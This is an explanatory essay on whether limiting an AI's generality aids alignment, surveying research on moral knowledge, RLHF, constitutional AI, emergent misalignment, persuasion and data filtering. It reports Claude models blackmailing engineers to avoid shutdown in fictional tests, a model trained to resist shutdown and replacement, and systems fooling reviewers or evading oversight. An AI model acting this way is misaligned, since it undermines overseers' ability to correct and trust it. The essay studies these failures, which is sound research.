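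When large language models chose actions themselves, with earlier scores listed in the prompt, they almost never picked an immoral one. The worst of nine models averaged about three immoral choices per run, and most averaged fewer than one. Immoral choices were so rare that the task showed little difference between the models. The models had also gone through alignment training, so the results can't be credited entirely to pretraining.

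### What improves with general ability

If broad ability brings an understanding of human values, more capable models should do better on tests of moral knowledge. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether more capable models do better on a wide range of safety tests. They gave each of 26 chat models one ability score, which combined its results on 12 ordinary tests covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. Then they measured how closely results on each safety test tracked that score, counting a higher result as safer.

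| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
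| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity part | −0.88 |

The tests of ordinary ability correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and ETHICS correlated with general ability more strongly than that. On this evidence, moral knowledge comes with general ability. Several other safety properties got worse as ability rose. More capable models gave in to users' opinions more often and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

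Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave. They caution against relying on this distinction without measuring how closely each new test follows ability, because intuitions about which tests would do so were often wrong. They wanted to warn companies against presenting gains in ability as progress on safety. Their results support one part of the objection to caps but count against any wider claim that general ability makes models safer overall. The models, which include versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral, all date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations are out of date.

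### Values or surface preferences

Recognising a moral consideration in a test question is easier than working out which value explains somebody's choices, and an assistant often sees only the choices. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned that she wants to make her own decisions will recommend any doctor who explains well, while one that has noticed only the doctors' shared specialty will recommend family doctors.

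The experiment creates such coincidences on purpose by starting each prompt with 4, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which one value always goes together with one superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer an option that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that serves justice and uses informal language. The test question then swaps the features, so the model has to predict whether the user will choose avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues took the values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. They had people check that the superficial features seemed trivial and that neither version of a feature seemed better than the other.

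Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, the newest from April 2025, gave 104,725 usable answers. They followed the value in 30 percent of cases, where guessing would have given 50 percent, and all nine scored below chance. Longer lists of examples made no difference. Larger models did no better. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model followed the value more often, and the average gap was about seven percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25 percent, apparently because they focused on the superficial features. Telling them directly to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33 percent.

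These models had the concepts. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values the options expressed, they matched options to values with high accuracy. But they were bad at inferring the value from the choices, and the chatbots that Khamassi and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

The 30 percent figure is hard to interpret because the examples fit both explanations equally well, so predicting that the user will stick with formal language isn't a logical mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a model shouldn't always choose the value. They describe their design as a worst case, since in ordinary life values and superficial habits differ often enough to tell them apart. People predicted the choice that fitted the value 91 percent of the time, but this isn't a fair comparison because the researchers had told them which value the user held. The comparison between model sizes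 is more informative because it doesn't depend on what the right rate would be. It doesn't support the idea that scale alone will teach a model to look for the value behind a choice.

### What behaviour can't settle

Even a perfect predictor of human behaviour could not determine what a person wants from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a set of rewards and a planner that turns those rewards into actions, with whatever mistakes and biases the person has. The learner sees only the actions. Any set of rewards is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the rewards and always produce that behaviour.

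Alice's trip to the fast-food restaurant has at least these three explanations:

- She wants nothing, and walks there out of blind habit.
- She wants exactly what she does at every step, and carries it out perfectly.
- She hates everything she does, and always chooses the worst action available to her.

All of these explanations predict every step she takes, so watching her for longer can't rule any of them out. Scientists usually choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation must reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour, and the three strange ones add almost nothing to that description. The sensible explanation, in which Alice wants the bakery and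 doesn't know about the unlocked building, is longer because it must also include her ignorance. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the sensible explanation adds almost no length. The measure depends somewhat on the programming language, but a language could be made to favour the sensible explanation only by building that explanation into it.

To get further, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, for example that people mostly act towards what they want, except for certain known kinds of error. Rane and colleagues gave the learner that guessed Alice's preference correctly one such assumption, that she planned sensibly given what she believed about the city. The theorem holds for narrow and general learners alike, so greater reasoning power doesn't remove the need for these assumptions.

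Human writing may supply the missing assumptions about how to infer what people want from what they do. People judge one another's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that these judgements often agree, which means people must share normative assumptions. Novels and letters are full of statements such as "he regretted it at once" or "she only went because she didn't know the bakery was open". A model that has learned to predict such statements has learned how people decide what somebody wanted. Treating a statement of regret as evidence of someone's wants is itself an assumption, so the logical problem remains. But for most purposes, developers would be satisfied with a system that attributed wants to people as other people do. A system that learned only from recorded movements, such as a driving system trained on camera footage, would need people to write these assumptions into it.

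### Text about people, or breadth of any kind

We can't tell from Ren and colleagues' correlation of 0.82 which part of a model's breadth gave it its moral knowledge. Language models train on mixed text, so the more capable models had usually seen more court reports and more organic chemistry. The other results are more specific. Alice's observer needed to know how people overlook things, and a better map would not have helped. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, small models built to compare the meanings of sentences came closer to human similarity judgements than GPT-3.5 did. The text-prediction argument concerns writing in which people want things and react to one another. A program trained on protein structures would become much more general if it were also trained on weather records and star catalogues, but it would learn nothing about why Anna was angry with Tom.

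Knowledge of other subjects still matters for foreseeing what an action will lead to, the third ability that Khamassi and colleagues require. Suppose someone asks a household assistant whether mixing two cleaning products will remove a stain. The assistant needs knowledge about people to understand that the person doesn't want to be poisoned, but it needs chemistry to recognize that the mixture gives off chlorine. Without the chemistry, it would approve the mixture. A system needs this kind of knowledge for the field in which it acts, and probably not for every field. Removing specialist subjects from training should therefore leave most of a model's understanding of values intact, but cause it to miss some harms in those subjects.

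A more direct test would train two models of equal size, one on ordinary text and the other on text with human interactions removed, and compare how well they learn values from the same feedback. None of these studies did that. It would be hard to do cleanly, because human concerns also appear in technical writing, such as the warnings about fumes in chemistry textbooks.

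## How alignment training uses what a model already knows

A pretrained model that can predict Anna's anger can also predict what Tom would say in his defence, or what a colleague who enjoyed the gossip would add. Alignment training, rather than pretraining, settles which of these people the model should sound like when it answers a user's question. It adds fairly little knowledge, and mostly makes some of the model's existing behaviours and concepts more likely to appear and others less likely. This supports the objection to caps, because developers can't strengthen a concept that a model never formed. But it also means a little bad training can bring out bad conduct that the model learned from its pretraining text.

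### Choosing among answers a model can already give

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version at the AI company Anthropic. Paid workers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which scores replies, and then trained the assistant by trial and error to produce replies with high scores.

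Many versions of this method also penalise the assistant for moving far from its starting point. In theory, such training ends with

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back, and a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and a landlord asks for a firm but polite letter to a tenant. The pretrained model writes a suitable letter 10 percent of the time, and the preference model gives that letter a score of 3. The other 90 percent of replies are rude or irrelevant and score 0. After training, the suitable letter appears 69 percent of the time. Now suppose that an even better letter, with a score of 5, depends on a point of tenancy law that the model barely knows, so that it would write that letter once in a million attempts. Training raises this to about once in 20,000.

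These numbers are invented, and in practice the rare letter would do even worse, because trial and error can only reward replies the model produces. Developers can add knowledge by writing the letter themselves and training the model on it. Long reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming can also build skills, so the claim about selection applies to training a model how to behave, not to all training after pretraining.

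Bai and colleagues found some direct evidence that alignment training uses what a model already knows. They took models already trained on Python code and gave them feedback training on ordinary conversations that contained almost no code. The larger models got better at writing short programs. The conversations can't have taught them much programming, and Bai and colleagues think the models had become better at following instructions in general. Putting a couple of code examples before the question, with no further training, worked slightly better.

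### Small and large models, 2021 to 2023

If alignment training draws on what a model already knows, it should work better on models that know more. Anthropic's early experiments mostly fit this prediction. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that the benefits of modest alignment measures grew with model size. Bai and colleagues then compared models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters (weights) on tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

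Feedback training made the small models worse at these tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on questions without worked examples and as well as before on questions with them. Bai and colleagues call the loss an "alignment tax" and the gain an "alignment bonus". These results call for some caution because the workers had mostly chatted with 52-billion-parameter models, so the feedback may have suited models of that size.

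Larger models were also better at learning two goals that conflict, helpfulness and harmlessness. A preference model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance when judging the other. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, the smallest preference model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent and the largest one's by 1.5 percent. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and can therefore apply each lesson to the right requests.

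Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model would avoid bias if simply asked to. They used assistants of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same human feedback data. One test describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab, then asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't reveal the answer, so the model should say it can't tell. The bias score is 0 for a model with no leaning towards stereotypes and 1 for a model whose answers all follow them.

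Without any instruction, the bias score stayed near 0 until models reached 22 billion parameters, then rose to about 0.20. Adding a sentence that asked for an unbiased answer cut the largest model's score by about 43 percent. Having the model first write out how it could avoid bias cut the score by about 84 percent. Ganguli and colleagues never defined bias for the models or showed them how the study measured it, so the models had to rely on a concept they already had.

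In another test, the model filled in a missing pronoun for a worker, such as a nurse. Plain English instructions could make the largest model's choices unrelated to the real share of women in each job, or make them match it almost perfectly. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, but the instructions changed how it used that knowledge. The models could also overcorrect. When advising a law professor on admissions to a class, the largest model favoured white applicants over otherwise identical Black applicants by 3 percentage points. After it was told to be fair and reasoned about it, it favoured Black applicants by 7 points.

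Ganguli and colleagues concluded that language models become able to correct bias on request at about 22 billion parameters. They attributed this to larger models being better at following instructions and understanding concepts such as stereotyping. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold. That number probably depends on how developers trained a particular family of models, and small models have improved a great deal since Ganguli's study.

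### One general principle or many specific ones

Anthropic had meanwhile developed constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human feedback with a language model's judgements. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. Given a question, two possible replies and one of the principles, a model chooses the reply that fits the principle better. The developers then train the preference model on these choices.

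*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared two constitutions. The specific one had four principles against each of five tendencies, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. The general one had a single question, worded nine ways, about which reply was better for humanity. In one wording, the question was which reply would please someone who "deeply loves humanity".

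At 175 billion parameters, the preference model trained on the general principle was nearly as good at spotting some of the five tendencies as the one trained on targeted principles. It was weakest at spotting an AI's insistence on having its own identity, preferring the harmless answer only about 60 percent of the time. It also beat a preference model trained on human feedback at recognising ordinary harmful replies, although its training included no examples labelled for that purpose. An assistant trained using this model and some human feedback on helpfulness was almost as harmless as one trained on specific rules, and expressed much less interest in power or survival. Without the feedback on helpfulness, the assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps.

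Kundu and colleagues trained preference models of five sizes. The smaller models learned to recognise ordinary harmfulness fairly well, but the general principle worked on the subtler tendencies only at 175 billion parameters. A pretrained model of that size made all the judgements, and only the size of the model learning from them varied. So the small models failed to pick up the principle even when they learned from almost 100,000 examples judged by a large model. The experiment didn't test how a small model would interpret the principle by itself.

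A principle this short saves developers from listing every rule, but it gets nearly all its content from pretraining. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, because the meaning of "good for humanity" will depend on culture, language and era in ways that nobody has measured. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal commentary, adds that a model may lean towards the perspectives best represented in its training data, and that developers may struggle to notice this before release. Kundu and colleagues also found that specific principles still give finer control over particular harms.

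All these experiments varied size, which is different from breadth. A small network trained on varied text is still a general model, though a weak one, and a narrow system may be large and excellent at its one subject. Like Ren and colleagues' correlations, these results don't show which part of a model's learning matters.

### Rules and the reasons behind them

Developers have since come to rely on much longer documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the differences in emphasis between the two companies to a disagreement over whether models should follow clear rules or develop good judgement and apply it to each case.

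OpenAI researchers introduced deliberative alignment in 2024. Developers train a model on examples in which it reasons about the relevant written rules before answering, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that comply. A rule can't mention every case it covers, so the model has to work out whether an unfamiliar request falls under it, which takes more understanding than copying approved answers.

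By 2026 researchers had begun to test whether teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour also helps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied the seriously unethical things that Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did in fictional tests. In one test, a model working as an agent learns that engineers plan to shut it down, and it has the means to blackmail one of them. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and averaged the rates of misconduct over three such tests.

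| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

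The advice conversations covered matters such as a copyright dispute, and the model never had to act in them, so they looked quite unlike the tests. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests, and the resulting model did better on a broader check for misbehaviour. Training on close copies of a test can hide a problem without solving it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

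Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice itself, drafting each answer, comparing the draft with the relevant part of the constitution, and then rewriting it. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misconduct stayed at 19 percent. The model could therefore write answers good enough to improve its own conduct, and training made it behave more like those answers. This is strong evidence for selection, though it comes from a company testing its own products on a small number of scenarios.

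Kutasov and colleagues also found a case in which training did add knowledge. The constitution was new to the model, which learned its contents better from artificial documents about it than from conversations. In one experiment, training on a mix of these documents and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The model still needed its earlier knowledge to understand the stories.

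Li and colleagues showed that documents like these can determine what a model learns from later examples. They first trained two copies of a small language model on documents that explained an assistant's cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, say, cream cheese to Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Explaining the value during training seems to help much more than the direct instruction that Ashkinaze and colleagues tried.

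The same method reduced misconduct in tests like those used on Claude. One 32-billion-parameter model misbehaved 68 percent of the time before training and 5 percent after it, and another went from 54 to 7 percent. Training based on deliberative alignment reduced these rates only to 48 and 14 percent. That comparison used only the first stage of deliberative alignment, without reinforcement learning, and on one of the two models it matched the first method's results when given far more examples.

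Li and colleagues also compared a document containing five bare rules with versions that added either reasons or more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misconduct. With bare rules, a model sometimes reinterpreted its own policies to justify a harmful act. In the model where such reinterpretation was most common, reasons lowered the rate from 20 to 2 percent, and detailed rules to 12 percent.

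In a smaller test, reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) used only mathematics problems to teach a model with 4 billion parameters to put its final answers in a box. The model then boxed 10.3 percent of its answers on other subjects. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answers, the figure rose to 94.5 percent. But a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes also raised the figure from 10.3 to 62.5 percent, which de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain. Stating the policy helped, but it may not account for the whole increase.

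They also found that harmless later training could erase good behaviour while leaving ability intact, as expected if alignment training had mainly changed which behaviours the model shows. Kutasov and colleagues report that their improvements survived reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning they tested itself rewarded harmless behaviour.

### When one bad habit spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues described an effect researchers now call emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they further trained models that had already been through alignment training, using answers containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, and they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised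 for code.

Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Training on secure code didn't produce the change, so further training on code wasn't the cause. Training on insecure code with an educational purpose didn't produce it either. A teacher who shows students a flaw and a programmer who slips one into a customer's software may write the same lines, but only the programmer is behaving badly. The change apparently depended on what the examples implied about the character of whoever was answering.

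Most answers stayed normal. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the procedure on the code-specialised model and found 6.6 percent of its coherent answers misaligned, with an uncertainty range of 4.3 to 10.1 percent. Betley and colleagues had reported 4.7 percent. A product that gave harmful advice once in every 15 or 20 answers would still be unusable.

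Later work suggests why a model learns the broad change more easily than the narrow one. A tool called a sparse autoencoder can break a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a feature that can push GPT-4o towards misconduct. This feature already existed in the pretrained model, before any alignment training, and responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four models with public weights. Bad training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Adjusting single features by hand made well-behaved models give misaligned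 answers up to 62 percent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

A crude calculation shows how such a feature makes the broad lesson easier. Suppose training can turn up a villainous character by an amount a, which affects every kind of answer, or build a habit confined to code by an amount b. Then

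misconduct in code = k × a + s × b

misconduct elsewhere = k × a

where k and s measure how strongly each change affects the answers. Training starts with a and b at zero and raises each in proportion to its effect, until misconduct in code reaches 1. At that point misconduct elsewhere is k² / (k² + s²). If the model already has a vivid idea of a villain and only a faint idea of a habit confined to code, so that k is 3 and s is 1, misconduct elsewhere reaches 0.9. If k is 1 and s is 3, it reaches only 0.1. The training examples never penalise the villain for turning up elsewhere, because they contain nothing but code. Real networks are far more complicated, and their measured rates of misconduct are much lower than 0.9, but they do tend to learn whatever takes the smallest change.

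The spread also has limits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared how a model represented each test question and the harmful training examples before it was trained on them. The less similar the representations were, the less the training affected the model's answer. Wynn and colleagues' learner generalized in much the same way, extending a rating from one action to another based on how similar the two seemed.

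The effects of good training can also spread. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that models rewarded directly for beneficial traits also behaved better on other subjects, in other kinds of test and on prompts designed to cause trouble. This is some evidence against Soares's view of how far good conduct can spread, though again only over small shifts. Giving reasons in the training text can also strengthen unwanted conduct. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model on arguments for its own continued operation. In new scenarios, it resisted shutdown and replacement most strongly when the training text had spelled out its own stake in continuing.

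### Whether a narrower model would gain less and spread less

In the crude calculation, k is the strength of a concept that links one kind of situation to others, whether the concept is a villain or a considerate helper. A cap on generality that weakened such concepts should reduce how much a model gains from good training, but it should also reduce how far the effects of bad training spread.

None of these studies tested this directly, because none gave the same good and bad lessons to models with broader and narrower training. The comparison of representations comes close, but it used different questions on the same model. Ganguli and colleagues found a similar pattern across model sizes. On the questions about stereotypes, models below 22 billion parameters showed little bias and responded little to a request to avoid it, while larger models showed more bias and responded more to the request.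 The small models may have been too weak to do either.

Specialising a general model doesn't seem to remove the link. The code-specialised model in Betley and colleagues' study was among the most affected, presumably because it retained a great deal of information about people. Distilling a general model into a narrow one might remove the link, because the smaller model could learn the skill without the characters, but these experiments didn't include distilled models.

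The effect also depends on how a system's generality is limited. A driving system trained only on camera footage and steering has learned nothing about villains that bad training could bring out, so such training would probably just make it a worse driver. But developers couldn't improve its conduct by explaining why cyclists need space. They would have to show or score the right behaviour case by case. Removing only texts on dangerous pathogens from a language model's training data should barely change how far good or bad training spreads to its other behaviour.

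## What happens when knowledge is deliberately left out

A cap on learning may leave out only some specialist facts. Some alignment researchers have proposed leaving out much more, including knowledge of people. They think a system's understanding of human wishes is both useful and dangerous, because a system that can predict what people will approve of can also win approval it doesn't deserve. Experiments since 2025 have tested smaller omissions. They suggest that developers can remove some knowledge with little downside, but that bad conduct can be harder to train out of a model that has read too little about it.

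### The case for leaving people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ask for more research on ways of building powerful AI that don't depend on modelling people. They use "human model" to mean a system's internal means of predicting people's judgments, such as whether they would approve of a described outcome. Approval is only a proxy for what people would want on reflection, so a system that optimizes hard for it will tend to find outcomes that people approve of but would not want on reflection.

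Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about checking the system's work. Suppose a city asks a powerful AI system to design its public transport. The developers aren't sure they have made it safe, so they run it in isolation on invented cities, then on stranger invented cities, and it returns sensible-looking plans with supporting figures and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think the developers should trust these plans more if the system knows about transport and nothing about its reviewers, because looking good is then better evidence that a plan is good. If the system also has an accurate picture of what reviewers look for, a plan may look good for that reason alone. They compare this to preparing for a test by studying past tests, where a student's marks become weaker evidence of knowledge of the subject as they rise.

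A short calculation shows the size of the effect. Let g be the share of the system's plans that are good, a the chance that reviewers approve a good plan, and f the chance that a bad plan fools them. Then

share of approved plans that are good = (g × a) / (g × a + (1 − g) × f)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of a system's transport plans are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. Half of the approved plans are then good. If the system knows its reviewers well enough to get 60% of its bad plans approved, only one in seven approved plans is good, although the reviewers are as careful as before. But transport is for passengers, so a system that understands people should also produce more good plans. If that understanding raised the share of good plans to 40%, half of the approved plans would be good again. The argument for leaving out knowledge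 of people therefore depends on whether that knowledge does more to improve the plans or to disguise the bad ones, and Kumar and Garrabrant don't measure either effect.

Leaving knowledge of people out of an AI system doesn't remove the risk that it will produce plans whose flaws people miss. Developers who reject a flawed plan will adjust the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when developers revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can aim for approval throughout its search. The risk is also smaller when something other than human opinion can check the results, as laboratory measurements do for predicted protein structures.

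Ordinary programming errors are another concern. If developers accidentally reverse the sign of an objective made of human preferences, the system will seek out whatever people most dislike. The same error in a system that solves abstract puzzles produces one that avoids solving them. A poorly secured system that cares about human values also gives blackmailers something to threaten. Kumar and Garrabrant expect the worst outcomes to depend on information about people, so a system without that information is less likely to cause them by accident. Emergent misalignment, in which a little bad training brings out villainous behavior learned from text, is a small real example of this kind of accident.

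Manipulation is the worry that most resembles things AI systems can already do. A system that hides its activities or breaks into a secure computer has to guess what mistakes its overseers will make and what loopholes they will overlook, and a good model of human psychology makes this easier. Two other worries are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system built to predict beings with goals might develop a part that pursues its own goals. Human models are thought to raise this second risk only slightly.

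### What a system without human models would lose

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is unclear how to use such a system well. A machine that proves theorems or manufactures objects atom by atom doesn't obviously lead to a better future. People would have to turn each useful task into one that makes no reference to people, either by themselves or with help from other systems that don't model people. As with the removal firm and the flat, the instructions would leave things out, and Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how a machine without a human model could fill them in.

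A system without human models may also lose to its competitors. Some human mental abilities may be worth copying, and information about human preferences may be hard to separate from them. Keeping all information about people out of a system is hard in any case. A transport network serves people, so any description of the task of designing one contains some information about them, and even a set of puzzles contains hints about whoever composed it.

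For these reasons they don't consider their arguments decisive. They advise deciding early whether to model people, because a project should either do it very well or not at all. For projects that don't, they suggest work on containment and on measuring a system's side effects. They also think a system trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to form models of people than one trained on human writing and video.

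Two reviewers on the forum where the essay appeared praised it for drawing attention to a neglected approach, and Garrabrant returned to the subject in a published exchange with Rohin Shah in 2021. Developers did the opposite of what the essay proposed. The most capable systems of 2026 are language models, which learn from the kind of text that Kumar and Garrabrant thought likely to produce human models.

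### How language models persuade

Researchers can therefore test the worry about manipulation on today's models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments, run with the UK's AI Security Institute between October 2025 and May 2026, covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The researchers compared each effect with that of a chat about a non-political subject.

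| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 such people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they moved people by 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement and was still 4.1 points less than the AI. The AI also beat canvassers at getting participants to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus they could otherwise keep. Compared with the neutral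 chat, canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

The source of the AI's lead in persuasion matters more than its size for the argument about human models. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect. Participants also rated the restricted AI nearly 12 points lower on both strength of argument and how much they had learned, and about 7 points lower on how well they felt it understood them.

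So the AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information, and much less by reading its partners better. Evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that AI messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but that an earlier Hackenburg study, from 2025, found only small gains from personalisation. An AI with a cap that removed knowledge of psychology would probably keep much of its advantage. Limiting the length and speed of replies, a cap on use, removed the advantage, though the limited model was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

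These experiments answer Kumar and Garrabrant only in part. The models argued openly for positions the researchers had assigned, which is different from concealing something from an overseer. All of them had learned from human text and could follow a stranger's objections, so the experiments can't show how persuasive a model would be if it knew nothing about people. The results for listeners are worrying, because accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally well, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner was giving them false ones. But most of the effect faded among participants who answered again five to ten months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4.

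### Removing facts about biological weapons

Data filtering usually has a much narrower target. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They sent any document containing at least two terms from a list to a small classifier, a program trained to tell worrying biology from harmless text. The screening used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. For the filtered models, they repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

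The unfiltered model correctly answered about half of a standard set of multiple-choice questions on the subject, where guessing would get a quarter right. On a harder version, in which the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Outside biology, O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss on tests of 53 academic subjects, physical common sense, picking a plausible next event in an everyday scene, and guessing the last word of a passage that makes sense only as a whole. The last two depend partly on following what people in a text are doing, so the filtered models seem to have kept that ability too. But these were small models without conversational training, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

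The effect of filtering also lasted. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further to restore what its makers removed. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of such training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what models protected by other methods could withstand. Adding false biology to the last stage of pretraining didn't help, and often made the filtered models better at the test questions, perhaps because it familiarised them with the subject.

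Filtering limited what the models learned but not how well they reasoned, so they could still use missing facts when someone supplied them. On a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well once they could read the scientific abstract containing the answer, as a model with a search tool might.

### Why unlearning works less well

Machine unlearning tries to remove knowledge after a model has learned it, which would save developers from repeating pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested a leading method, circuit breaking. It trains the model further to keep its internal activity the same on ordinary text, but to turn that activity in an unrelated direction on text about the dangerous subject, so that later parts of the network can't use it. Under ordinary questioning, this worked about as well as filtering. It also stopped models from using dangerous facts they had been given, which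 filtering can't do.

Further training on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological weapons quickly undid circuit breaking, while models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge. Other methods had generally failed within a few hundred steps of training meant to undo them. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, suggest that this happens because later training typically adds a thin wrapper over a model's abilities, which makes them look changed but leaves them intact, so a little more training can bring them back.

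If alignment training mostly selects among behaviours a model already has, it can't easily delete them. Combining data filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection, although no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing facts. Limits on what a model learns are therefore most robust when developers decide on them before pretraining begins.

### When toxic text helps

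Filtering has a different effect when its target is offensive language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between zero and 25 percent of the training data. As expected, models trained on more of it, up to 20 percent, produced more toxic text when the researchers did not intervene. These models also recognised toxicity better, and attempts to make models less toxic worked better on those trained on some 4chan text.

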